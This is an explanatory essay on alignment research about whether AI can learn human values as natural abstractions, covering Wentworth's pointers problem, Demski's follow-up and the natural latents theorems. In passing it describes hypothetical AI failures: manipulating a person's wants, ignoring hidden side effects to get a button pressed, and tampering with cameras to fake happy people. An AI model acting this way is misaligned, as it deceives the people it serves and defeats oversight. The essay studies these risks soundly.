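# Human values as natural abstractions: can an AI find them and be pointed at them?

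## What it would mean for an AI to find human values

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Researchers often call the target "human values", meaning roughly whatever people care about, want or think worth doing. Nobody has written those values down in a form that a machine could follow, and some researchers doubt that anybody could. Others hope that nobody needs to. They argue that an AI that learns to predict the world well must also learn to predict people, and so will form an internal representation of what people value. Researchers would then have to find that representation and make the AI pursue the values it represents.

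This hope assumes that people have definite values to find, that ordinary training leads a machine to find them, and that what it finds can then be used to steer what it does.

### Learning, modelling and representing

In value learning, an AI uses data instead of a written specification to learn what people value. The case for it goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Complexity of value* considers an AI that has to be complete on the day its developers finish it, with no further chance to look at humans. Its preferences would need to contain a large amount of information before it did acceptably right things, and no short formula would be enough. Value learning lets that information come from people.

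Most methods infer values from behaviour. But de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can demonstrate by acting, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. The housemate has the same problem if he has only seen the others clean the kitchen and must guess how they feel about the bathroom.

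A world model is an agent's internal account of how the world works, which the agent uses to predict what it will observe. For example, a pedestrian who hears a siren behind a row of houses waits at the kerb because she uses her world model to predict that an ambulance she cannot see is about to come round the corner.

Her model contains many latent variables, which are quantities she never observes directly but infers from what she does observe. Another person's happiness is the standard example. At dinner, we infer that a friend is happy from their smile and voice, sometimes wrongly, because people can force a smile. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of what people care about is latent in this sense. Even trees and cars are strictly latent variables, since the eye receives light and the mind infers the object. People also care about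 the latent variable itself, not their estimate of it. They want the friend to be happy, not just to smile more convincingly.

An artificial neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, turns each input into lists of numbers called activations, with one number for each unit in a layer. A thousand such numbers fix a point in a thousand-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A concept can correspond to a direction in that space. The direction need not line up with any single unit, in the same way that uphill on a map may lie somewhere between north and east.

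To find a direction for "tree", a researcher can collect pictures with trees and comparable pictures without them, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activations with trees) − (average activations without trees)

The score of a new picture is the product h · v, where h is the list of activations that the picture produces. Suppose a layer has only two units, with average activations of (4, 3) for pictures with trees and (1, 2) for pictures without. The direction v is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). A new picture with activations (5, 2) scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17, and another with activations (1, 1) scores 4. The group averages score 15 and 5, so the first picture is closer to the tree average and the second is closer to the average without trees. A result like this would show that the layer holds information about trees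 in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses that information.

### Origins of the question

The question grew out of a series of online essays. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user specifies that her distance from the building's centre should grow. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every patch leaves further gaps, and Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. *Value is Fragile* (2009) added that omitting a single value can ruin the result. A mind with almost every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one highly optimised experience forever.

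Both essays made the target look very hard to specify. In 2020, Wentworth asked whether an AI might learn it anyway. *Alignment By Default* compares human values with trees, which are also complicated products of evolution that nobody has fully specified. Yet networks trained only for prediction often end up with a simple internal representation of "tree", such as a single unit or a direction. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at because it carries information that helps predict other parts. The post suggests that human values may be natural abstractions too. *The Pointers Problem*, published later that year, raises the more basic problem of identifying what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the latent variables that a person's values are about.

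### Three claims that share a name

People who discuss whether an AI could find human values soon ask whether values are "objective". The word covers at least three different claims:

- Claim A: the things people value, such as people, trees and happiness, are real patterns in the world.
- Claim B: what humans value is itself a real pattern, a fact about humans that a learner can get right or wrong.
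- Claim C: there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone's attitudes.

For the purposes of claim A, a pattern is real if it helps with prediction. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of an alien with a radically different world model, who could still notice that trees recur across the Earth and that examining one tree yields information about others. Claim B applies the same standard to the valuing. Claim C is a different kind of claim, which philosophers often express in terms of stance-independence. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo explains that a fact is stance-independent, roughly, if a full account of what makes it so need not mention anyone's actual or hypothetical attitudes.

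A person can accept A and reject B. Suppose a town must decide whether to fell an old oak to make room for a playground. The residents agree about what an oak is, what a child is, and roughly how happy the playground would make the children. An AI could learn all of this. But when asked how much the oak matters to them, the residents name a high figure if the question is what they would accept for losing it, a low figure if the question is what they would pay to keep it, and a third figure after a public meeting. An observer might conclude that the oak and the children are real, but that before anyone asked there was no fact about how much the town valued one against the other. Wentworth expresses a milder doubt in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), writing that we do not know what human values are, or even whether they are a thing at all.

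It is also possible to accept B and reject C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everybody could be wrong about that. Its being worth $1000 seems to depend on us, because if we all thought it worth more, it would be worth more. People can still know the price, and a careless buyer can get it wrong. Someone who accepts B and rejects C thinks of human values in much the same way. There is a fact about what people value, which an AI could learn or get wrong, and people's attitudes are enough to make it a fact.

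*Value is Fragile* comes close to this position. Yudkowsky holds that human values have a physical representation in human brains and do not emerge in all possible minds, so an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would never notice that its goal was a mistake. A believer in moral facts could agree, since such facts might exist without every mind responding to them. In the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth more explicitly accepts that if basically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should, by the standard of their own values, torture animals. The commenter who had pressed the point thought Wentworth far too confident, given how hard the philosophy of morality is.

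The hope that an AI will find human values depends on A and B, but not on C. A moral error theorist, who thinks that statements such as "stealing is wrong" are meant to be true but never are, can still accept that most people object to theft and that an AI could learn this.

Claim B does not specify which humans it is about. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects that the phrase may refer to the values of the speaker, of any single individual, of most humans, or of humans as they would be after reflection, and that it does not separate what people prefer from what is morally good. One reply defends the vagueness on the grounds that newcomers rush to debate which values an AI should have, when the harder technical problem is how to point an AI at anything at all. That is a fair reason to use a loose term in an introductory conversation, but it is less helpful for judging claim B, because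 a definite pattern might exist in one person's values and not in those of humanity taken together.

### Discovery and construction

The disagreement over claim B has two main sides. The discovery view holds that human values are a structure that exists before anyone tries to learn them. Both a learner and the person who holds the values can therefore be right or wrong about that structure.

On the construction view, how people elicit, interpret or reflect on human values at least partly determines what those values are. Before that process, there is no complete answer for a learner to get right. Two reasonable procedures might reach different answers without either being wrong.

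*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives one version of the discovery view. It distinguishes a person's actual values from their estimate of those values, and treats the brain's reward signals as evidence about the actual values. The values are real to the extent that one consistent set of valuations compactly summarises those signals. For example, someone who believes they value power may feel unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on other people to get it. According to the essay, this person's values may have been the same all along, and they may have been wrong about how much they valued power. A supporter of the construction view could reply that the moment of choice helped to form the person's values. The essay accepts that its claim is empirical. If the reward signals did not compress in this way, the sceptic would be right.

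The construction view is different from constructivism in moral philosophy. According to PhilPapers' *Moral constructivism*, constructivists hold that a moral judgement or principle is correct because a suitable procedure, usually correct practical reasoning, produces it. That is a view about moral truth, so it belongs with the debate over claim C. A philosopher could accept it and still regard what people want today as a plain psychological fact.

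Someone can deny that people have a utility function, a rule giving every outcome a number for how good it is, without thinking that human values are constructed. Values could be untidy and still exist to be studied. A comment on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* rejects the search for one true utility function but still recommends that AIs study human values cautiously and by experiment, as researchers in a soft science would.

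### Having the concept and having the goal

Even if the discovery view is correct and an AI learns what people value, the AI may not care about it. A value concept is a learner's representation of what humans value or call good, whether or not it influences what the learner does. An operative goal is whatever steers the learner's behaviour. People can also understand what others value without making it their own goal. A con artist who preys on the lonely may understand very well what companionship means to them, and use that understanding to take their money.

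In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to correct readers who thought the essay said a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand or predict human values. Yudkowsky writes that the essay was about how much has to go into the machine's goals, and that a machine could predict human values accurately without sharing any of them.

What humans value also differs from what they call good. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* ties a person's values to the yearning they feel when imagining something, and describes goodness as largely what parents, teachers, books and films tell people they ought to value. An AI that learns from human writing may form a clear concept of what people are told to value and a much poorer one of what they yearn for. A researcher who finds a direction for "good" in its activations would still have to establish which of the two concepts that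 direction represents.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth is much more pessimistic about a system pursuing human values than about it learning them. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would learn a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on data about what humans want would produce a system that pursues those values. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, in line with the post's overall estimate of about 10%. These figures are one researcher's judgements from 2020, not measurements.

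## The pointers problem

We can't ask whether an AI has learned what a person values until we say what it is supposed to learn. In 2020, Wentworth thought nobody could say this properly, and regarded that as the main conceptual barrier to alignment. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the difficulty arises because the latent variables a person cares about belong to that person's world model, and an AI's model may be very different.

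### A person as an expected utility maximiser

To make the difficulty precise, Wentworth replaces the human with a simplified Bayesian agent, which holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability when it observes something new. Its world model is a causal graph, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow might run from "my friend got the job" to "my friend is happy", and another from there to "my friend is smiling". The agent also has a utility function u, defined over complete states of the model.

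An agent like this chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard recipe: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, then add up the results. For Wentworth's agent, this becomes

EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | o, do(a)) × u(x)

Here a is an action, o is everything the agent has observed so far, and x is one state of the agent's model, with a value for every variable. do(a) means that the agent takes action a, rather than just learning that a has happened.

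Suppose a woman is deciding whether to phone a friend, and cares only about whether he is happy this evening. She assigns a utility of 10 if he is and 0 if he is not. She thinks he will be happy with probability 0.8 if she phones and 0.5 if she does not. Phoning has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and not phoning has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she phones. But 8 is only her estimate. The true utility will be either 10 or 0, and she cares about that rather than the estimate, even though she may never find out which it was if he hides his moods well.

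Every part of the formula belongs to the woman's model. P contains her beliefs, x ranges over the states of her model, and u assigns numbers only to those states. An AI with a better model may not be able to help her by keeping her utility function and replacing her probabilities with its own more accurate ones, because its model may have different variables. If it does, and y is a complete state of the AI's model, then u(y) has no meaning. Wentworth calls this a type error, a term from programming.

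To repair the formula, the AI needs a translation g, which takes a state of the AI's model and returns the values of the woman's variables:

EU(a) = Σᵧ P_AI(y | o, do(a)) × u(g(y))

If the AI's model consisted of the positions of atoms, for example, g would have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a happy friend. In this notation, the pointers problem is to find g, and to recognise when no g exists. Wentworth also asks what it would mean for variables in different models to correspond.

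### Three cases

Wentworth opens with an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country the person rarely hears about. Suppose the person assigns a utility of 10 to a world without a genocide and 0 to a world with one, and thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden genocide when the pictures look ordinary. They then estimate a utility of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for every world with ordinary pictures, whether or not a genocide is happening there. Pictures of mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, would bring the estimate close to 0. An AI that learns from these rankings may conclude that the person wants mass graves kept out of the news.

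The mistake here is to treat the person's estimate of utility as the utility itself. Wentworth adds that even this diagnosis assumes an answer to the pointers problem, because an estimate can be wrong only if a true value exists.

If the AI asked the person to rank descriptions of its possible actions instead of pictures, the person would have to predict what each action would do. They would need enough processing power to follow all the consequences, and an accurate enough model to get them right. The actions would also have to fit into their model. A premodern thinker could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering, however long they thought about them.

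In another of Wentworth's cases, a person values the happiness of ghosts. Here the translation itself fails, because an accurate model of the world has no variable corresponding to a ghost for g to return.

Many readers saw no problem here, since if there are no ghosts then no ghosts are unhappy. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, responded with a harder case in a 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*. In his example, someone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors in everything they do, and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. If they learned that ghosts do not exist, they might keep those values and drop the explanation. They might give up everything they had justified through ghosts and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. An AI might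 be able to predict which they would do, but the person does not trust their own first reaction and would want to think carefully before anyone treated it as their real values.

One commenter on Demski's post was not very worried, because most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts, and someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. That seems right about ghosts, but the case matters more if the same thing could happen to most of what people care about. Demski's concern is that hardly any of the things people refer to when they express their values are "real" by the standards of physics, so an AI might predict the world accurately using quite different concepts. Another researcher called this a very sceptical hypothesis, arguing that people can want more tables without tables being part of fundamental physics, and that an AI could work out the human concept,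 adjust it in ways people would endorse, and use it. Demski agreed, but thought that few people were proposing AI designs that would do this.

The remaining case concerns people one will never meet. Suppose a woman's utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness:

u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

If she is deciding what to cook for her brother, and his happiness is X₃, then only f₃(X₃) differs between her options, and all the other terms cancel when she compares those options. She can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him, because nothing she does has a predictable effect on him. Wentworth compares a person's world model to a program that calculates a quantity only when it needs it. In a reply to Demski, he also suggests that people probably never evaluate their values as a whole, but only compare actions that differ in a few simple ways.

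An AI that watches the woman's choices will therefore learn nothing about how much she values the stranger, because that term has never affected a choice, so the AI cannot infer u from her behaviour. This is one of several reasons why behaviour does not uniquely determine preferences. For any agent that cares about latent variables, there is even a possible agent that behaves identically but cares only about its own observations and actions.

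### Whose model should the AI use?

An AI could avoid translation by planning with the person's own model. The utility function would then make sense, but the predictions might be wrong. A patient four hundred years ago might have wanted a doctor to bring his four humours back into balance. In his model, bloodletting does this, so an AI that used his model would bleed him. An AI that used modern physiology would not bleed him, but its model would contain no humours to balance. Wentworth describes this choice as a rock and a hard place. Improving the AI's model does not remove the dilemma, because designers cannot choose the human's model.

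One reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the dilemma looked worse than it was because the simplified agent has a single fixed model, whereas real people learn. The patient believed in humours, but he could have come to accept another hypothesis, so his values would have to make sense under each hypothesis he might adopt. This makes the dilemma less stark, but we still need an explanation of how one utility function can apply to all of those hypotheses.

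Demski uses depression as a more modern example. People talk about depression as a single condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could only think of it as one thing, and an AI understood all the linked problems but had no variable for depression. The AI should not aim to convince people that it had cured their depression. It also should not use the cruder human model, because it would then treat people less effectively.

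Demski suggests that people should judge the AI's model by their own standards. They need reason to believe that the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is tracks the truth. It need not track their own estimate, since an AI could achieve that by fooling them. People already trust others in this way. A patient may think that an experienced psychiatrist is a better judge of his depression than he is, although he could not follow her theory of it.

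Demski and Wentworth disagree about how general a solution could be. Demski doubts that there is always a good translation between two models, and thinks the right way to handle a mismatch depends on what the person would endorse. If an AI had a perfect copy of someone's utility function but firmly believed that the moon is made of cheese, that person would have good reason not to trust its plans. Wentworth expects that a general method exists, provided it can report a failure in cases like ghosts instead of returning a wrong answer. The method Wentworth has in mind relies on natural latents, a mathematical condition under which one agent can translate a variable into another agent's model. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and collaborator David Lorell report that they spent most of 2023 and 2024 on this work.

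A more recent version of the dilemma concerns AI much more capable than people. According to a footnote in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), a superintelligent AI would have a different and stronger predictive model than humans do, so theorems about natural latents would not apply to it. The footnote gives no detailed argument, but if the claim is correct, the translation would fail when people most need it.

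### Five problems under one name

Discussions of the pointers problem often treat several difficulties as one, and Demski separates five of them. The background to these difficulties is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that roughly tracks what people want usually stops doing so once someone optimises hard for it. If that is right, an AI with an approximate version of human values may not be good enough.

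Suppose a woman asks an AI to look after her elderly father. Each of Demski's problems could arise:

- Amplified values: she cannot judge a plan that covers years of medicine, money and family life. What would it mean for her to judge it better, and still by her own values?
- The compressed pointer: she cannot write down everything she cares about. She has to give the AI a small amount of information that leads it to learn the rest.
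- Identifiability: she visits her father every Sunday, which fits affection, duty and hope of an inheritance equally well.
- Ontology mismatch: she wants her father to be "himself" again, and the AI's medical model has no such variable.
- Manipulation: the AI may find it easier to change what she wants than to provide it, for instance by persuading her that a clean room is all her father needs.

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch, with some discussion of amplified values. This fits the three cases fairly well. The ghost case is an extreme mismatch, and the hidden genocide shows how badly people judge whole worlds from a few pictures. The case of people one will never meet is mostly a problem of identifiability.

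The distinction matters because solving one problem can leave the others unsolved. If the AI had a perfect record of the daughter's values, it would still need to know what "himself" meant in medical terms. Even if it knew that too, it might still try to change her mind. Demski considers an AI that always serves a person's values as they are at this moment, so that it gains nothing by altering them. But the AI's goal would then change whenever the person's values did, so it might undo its own earlier work.

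### Having the concept is not having a pointer

One researcher asked Wentworth why the pointers problem would remain if an advanced AI understood English very well, and so presumably understood what people mean by "happiness". Wentworth answered that the AI has to do what people mean, not just know it. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often a man presses a button, and he promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he intends, but it has no reason to avoid dangerous side effects that he will not notice until after pressing it.

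The researcher replied that this was a different problem. Wentworth defined the pointers problem as finding which variables in the AI's model correspond to those in the human's. Making the AI care about those variables is a question of motivation. If a person and an alien talk until they have the same understanding of human happiness, but the alien still does not care about it, it seems odd to say that they have failed to identify what "happiness" refers to.

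Wentworth responded by distinguishing between a concept existing in the AI and having a pointer to it. A pointer is possible only if the AI has some structure that corresponds to the human concept, but that structure could exist without anyone knowing where it is or how to refer to it. The pointers problem is to specify what people mean well enough that an AI that followed the specification would do it. On this account, getting the AI to follow specifications is a separate part of alignment.

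What counts as a good enough specification depends on how the AI can be influenced. The researcher illustrated this with four aliens, and Wentworth's reply explains what a pointer would have to get right for each:

| How people can influence the alien | The pointer | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys any command it understands | An English phrase | Include everything the alien would not guess |
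| It learns from rewards | A set of examples | Reward the intended thing and nothing that merely resembles it |
| Surgeons can alter its brain | A particular group of neurons | Pick out the neurons for the right concept, in a way that stays reliable |
| Breeders can change its descendants over millennia | A very long period of supervision | Much the same as for rewards, with less help from what the alien already knows |

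In each case, the pointer could miss its target even though the alien already had the right concept. A researcher who finds a value concept in an AI has shown that a pointer is possible, and may have a good candidate for one. She would still have to check that it is the concept people meant and not a similar one.

Even with a correct pointer to human values, developers would still have to build a system that acts on those values and keeps doing so under strong optimisation, as the LessWrong forum's entry on *The Pointers Problem* explains. They may also want an AI to report truthfully on what it has inferred. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem using a system that could tamper with its cameras to show happy people.

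### Is there a unique set of values to point at?

All of this assumes that the person has one utility function. A commenter objected that real people have neither a single set of true values nor a single model of the world. An observer who describes someone's values must first choose how to divide the world into things like "behaviour" and "mistakes", and there are many reasonable ways to do this. The commenter compared values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is the true approximation. If values are like this, the most an AI can do is model the person sensibly and satisfy the values in that model, because the person has no single set of true values to maximise.

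Wentworth accepts that human values are probably a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat to share with her mother and her son. Both would be happier in flat A than in flat B, so she prefers A. In flat C, her son would be happier than in A but her mother less happy, and she may have no preference between A and C. Her values would behave like two utility functions, one for her son's happiness and one for her mother's, and she would prefer one flat to another only when both functions ranked it higher. But each function still depends on a latent variable in her model. An AI would need to know what her mother's happiness corresponds to, just as it would if she had a single utility function.

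This shows that the pointers problem remains when preferences have gaps. It does not answer the commenter's main point, that two good models of the same person might attribute different values to her. Wentworth responds to that point with another comparison. Suppose an engineer writes a utility function into a robot. Someone who studied the robot's circuits and someone who studied its code might attribute different goals to it, yet "the utility function I wrote into the robot" still refers to one thing. The comparison is weaker for people because nobody wrote a utility function into them, and whether they contain anything similar is the question in dispute.

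By January 2025, Wentworth was treating that question as an empirical one. His example is a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. The wish makes sense only if the hens have a pecking order. If hen A pecked B, B pecked C and C pecked A, no hen could be third. Hens do form at least an approximate order, but that is an empirical finding and could have turned out otherwise. If they didn't, the farmer would have to make them form one, or go back to his reasons for wanting the new hen to be third.

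Talk of one person's values depends on the pattern described in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, in which the brain's reward signals are evidence about those values. This is a change of emphasis from 2020, when Wentworth wrote that the conceptual difficulty lay in the pointers and not in the values. The later account keeps the latent variables. Wentworth still regards the form that goals take as a central open question, but is now at least as unsure whether humans fit the pattern at all.

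Most examples that researchers have worked through in detail do not test this. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), Wentworth and Lorell usually illustrate their mathematics with things like dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely with friendship, loyalty or goodness.

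## Natural abstractions and the mathematics of shared concepts

An AI can translate a variable from a person's model most easily if its own model already contains something equivalent. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this for many everyday concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains the information that is relevant far away.
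- Convergence: a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

A sled has far more atoms than anyone could track, but a few variables are enough to predict its speed. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mathematical one. The world could have good summaries that only some learners find, or AIs could converge on summaries that no human uses.

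Convergence also requires the summaries to be distinct. For a spinning gear with speed ω and temperature T, one learner might track ω and T separately, while another tracks only the product ω²T. If every mixture worked equally well, each learner could settle on a slightly different one, and they would rarely share a concept. Under the hypothesis, learners therefore choose from a roughly discrete set, which includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them.

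### A box of gas

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, which *The Plan* works through, is an ideal gas, a box of molecules that affect one another only when they collide. An observer who knew the position and velocity of every molecule almost exactly could predict their motion for a moment. But each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an initial error of one part in a trillion would be as large as the velocity itself after twelve collisions.

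When gas molecules in a box collide, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box don't change. After a short time, these three quantities contain everything that helps an observer predict the molecules' motion, and the best possible prediction is a standard statistical distribution based on them. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because none of them can measure the starting state of a real gas without error. The explanation depends almost entirely on the gas rather than on the mind that studies it.

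The gas example strongly supports abstractability, but it is an unusually clear case. An old house keeps thousands of traces of its past, and it is much less obvious which of them every observer would have to track.

Wentworth's earlier Telephone Theorem extends part of the argument to other systems. When information passes from one part of a system to the next over a long distance, like a message in a game of telephone, it survives only if each step approximately conserves it. In the gas, information about energy survives, while information about the path of a single molecule is lost. The later mathematics starts from the related observation that information must be present in many places at once if it travels a long way.

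### Two models of the same room

Two people can make identical predictions and still think in different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point about scientific theories, which may agree on every possible observation but have quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can still be sure of finding its own concept in the model of another agent that makes the same predictions.

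Their two agents, Alice and Bob, are ideal Bayesian reasoners who each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Suppose these are the pictures from cameras in opposite corners of a room, an example from *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026). Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of pictures:

P_A(x₁, x₂) = P_B(x₁, x₂)

But they explain the pictures with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Alice might think about people and furniture, and Bob about the coordinates of surfaces.

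A latent variable satisfies mediation if the two observables are independent once we know its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

If Alice already knows exactly what is in the room, she learns nothing more about the second picture from the first. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die with an unknown bias. Earlier rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias, so someone who knows the bias can ignore them.

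A latent variable satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is an example, because any small patch from a photograph of the bicycle is enough to reveal it.

Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. The first picture mediates between the two pictures, because someone who has already seen it learns nothing about the second by looking at it again. But it isn't redundant, because it includes noise from the first camera that can't be worked out from the second picture. The number 7 is redundant, since it is the same whichever picture you have, but it contains no information about the room and so can't mediate.

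A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains everything the observables share and nothing else. Temperature is a natural latent over well-separated chunks of a gas. We can work it out from any chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no information about the details of another.

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see only one observable. The mediation error is the information that one observable still gives about the other after we know the latent.

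### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The paper's first theorem concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′, over the same observables, X₁ and X₂. If Λ satisfies mediation, any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Λ. If Λ′ satisfies redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each contain Λ′. When both conditions hold, Λ must also contain Λ′, so Λ determines Λ′.

For two observables, we can check the exact case in a few lines. Suppose there is one sofa in the room, either red or blue, and both cameras always show its colour. Now fix a value λ of the mediator, and suppose that the sofa is red with probability p given λ. Because the pictures are independent given λ, the probability that the first shows a red sofa and the second shows a blue one is

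p × (1 − p)

But this can never happen, because both cameras show the same sofa. So p(1 − p) = 0, and p is either 0 or 1. This means that λ determines the colour. The same argument works for anything that can be determined from either picture alone.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example of the approximate version, Carol has a coin of unknown bias Λ and thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1000 times and records the median, which is effectively whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1000 flips.

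The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′, and the second batch usually has the same median. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

A rough calculation explains this number. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or roughly 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. Carol thinks there is about a 6% chance of this. In that case, the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

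For two observables, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ:

error ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So someone who knows the coin's bias almost knows which side came up more often in the first batch. A more careful proof, which Wentworth and Lorell leave to the reader, reduces the bound to 0.058 bits.

The median is not a natural latent. If Carol knows only that the coin usually lands heads, the chance of heads might be 60% or 95%, so the first batch would still help her predict the second. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, because the batches are independent given the bias and each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

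### When translation is guaranteed

The second theorem answers the question about Alice and Bob. If they agree about the observables and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation, then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows from the first theorem. Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, so Bob's determines hers, even if she does not know which latent he uses.

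For the "only if" direction, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these are the redundancy condition. Since her latent already satisfies mediation, it is a natural latent.

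If a variable meets the conditions, the theorem guarantees that the translation g exists, so the pointers problem has a solution for that variable. If Bob's latent is natural too, the translation works in both directions and the two latents contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory, with today's scientist as Alice and a future one as Bob.

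In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter suggests that an AI could learn about things a human has not observed. If the AI's latent satisfies mediation and the human's satisfies redundancy, the human could in principle work out the value they care about from the AI's latent. But the commenter adds that people often care about things that observations from ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, such as a friend's happiness when all we have is one smile and one sentence on the phone.

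### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. A human and an AI will never do so, and small differences between their predictions can matter a great deal.

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe an extreme case that they found themselves. Someone sends a message X₁ of a million random bits along a cable, and X₂ is the message received. Alice is nearly certain that the cable copies the message perfectly, and Bob is nearly certain that it is broken and produces random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion.

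By a standard measure, Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Yet both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

One commenter thought this was how things should be, since Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the cable, and a short scientific paper can also change how its readers divide up a system. The commenter doubted that two AIs with slightly different training data would differ this way. That may be right, but the theorem alone does not show it. Wentworth and Lorell have a partial repair that constructs the latents by a particular method and bounds how much they differ. They call the bound mediocre because it gets worse as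 the number of observables grows. In September 2025, the discussion of *Natural Latents* still acknowledged the gap.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. In 2023, three researchers who had written out some of Wentworth's early proofs in full objected that the choice of variables can create or remove redundancy. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1. If the observables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side the particles are on. But a physicist could describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The redundancy is then gone, because the distance is close to 0 on either side and only the centre of mass distinguishes them.

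Wentworth replied that physics gives us a strongly preferred way to divide things up, because causes act locally. A description that mixed together five distant patches of space would be strange, and we don't perceive the world that way. Within a single patch, it doesn't matter which description we choose. One critic was not convinced, since physicists commonly use the centre of mass. Locality seems a good answer for trees and dogs, where the observables can be different places and times, but it is less clear what the separate parts of a promise would be.

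Even the way observations are grouped affects the error bounds. A die's bias should be an approximate natural latent over 1000 rolls, but Wentworth and Lorell get poor bounds when they treat each roll as a separate observable. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another gives much better bounds.

### How often do natural latents exist?

Neither theorem shows that a natural latent exists in any particular case. For two observables X₁ and X₂, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is always the same whether we compute it from X₁ or X₂, and the observables are independent once we know that quantity.

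This condition is very demanding. Suppose the heights of two brothers follow a joint bell curve. Each brother's height helps predict the other's, but no feature of one height exactly determines any feature of the other, so a redundant variable cannot contain any information. A mediator must contain whatever makes the heights correlated, so no latent can be both redundant and a mediator.

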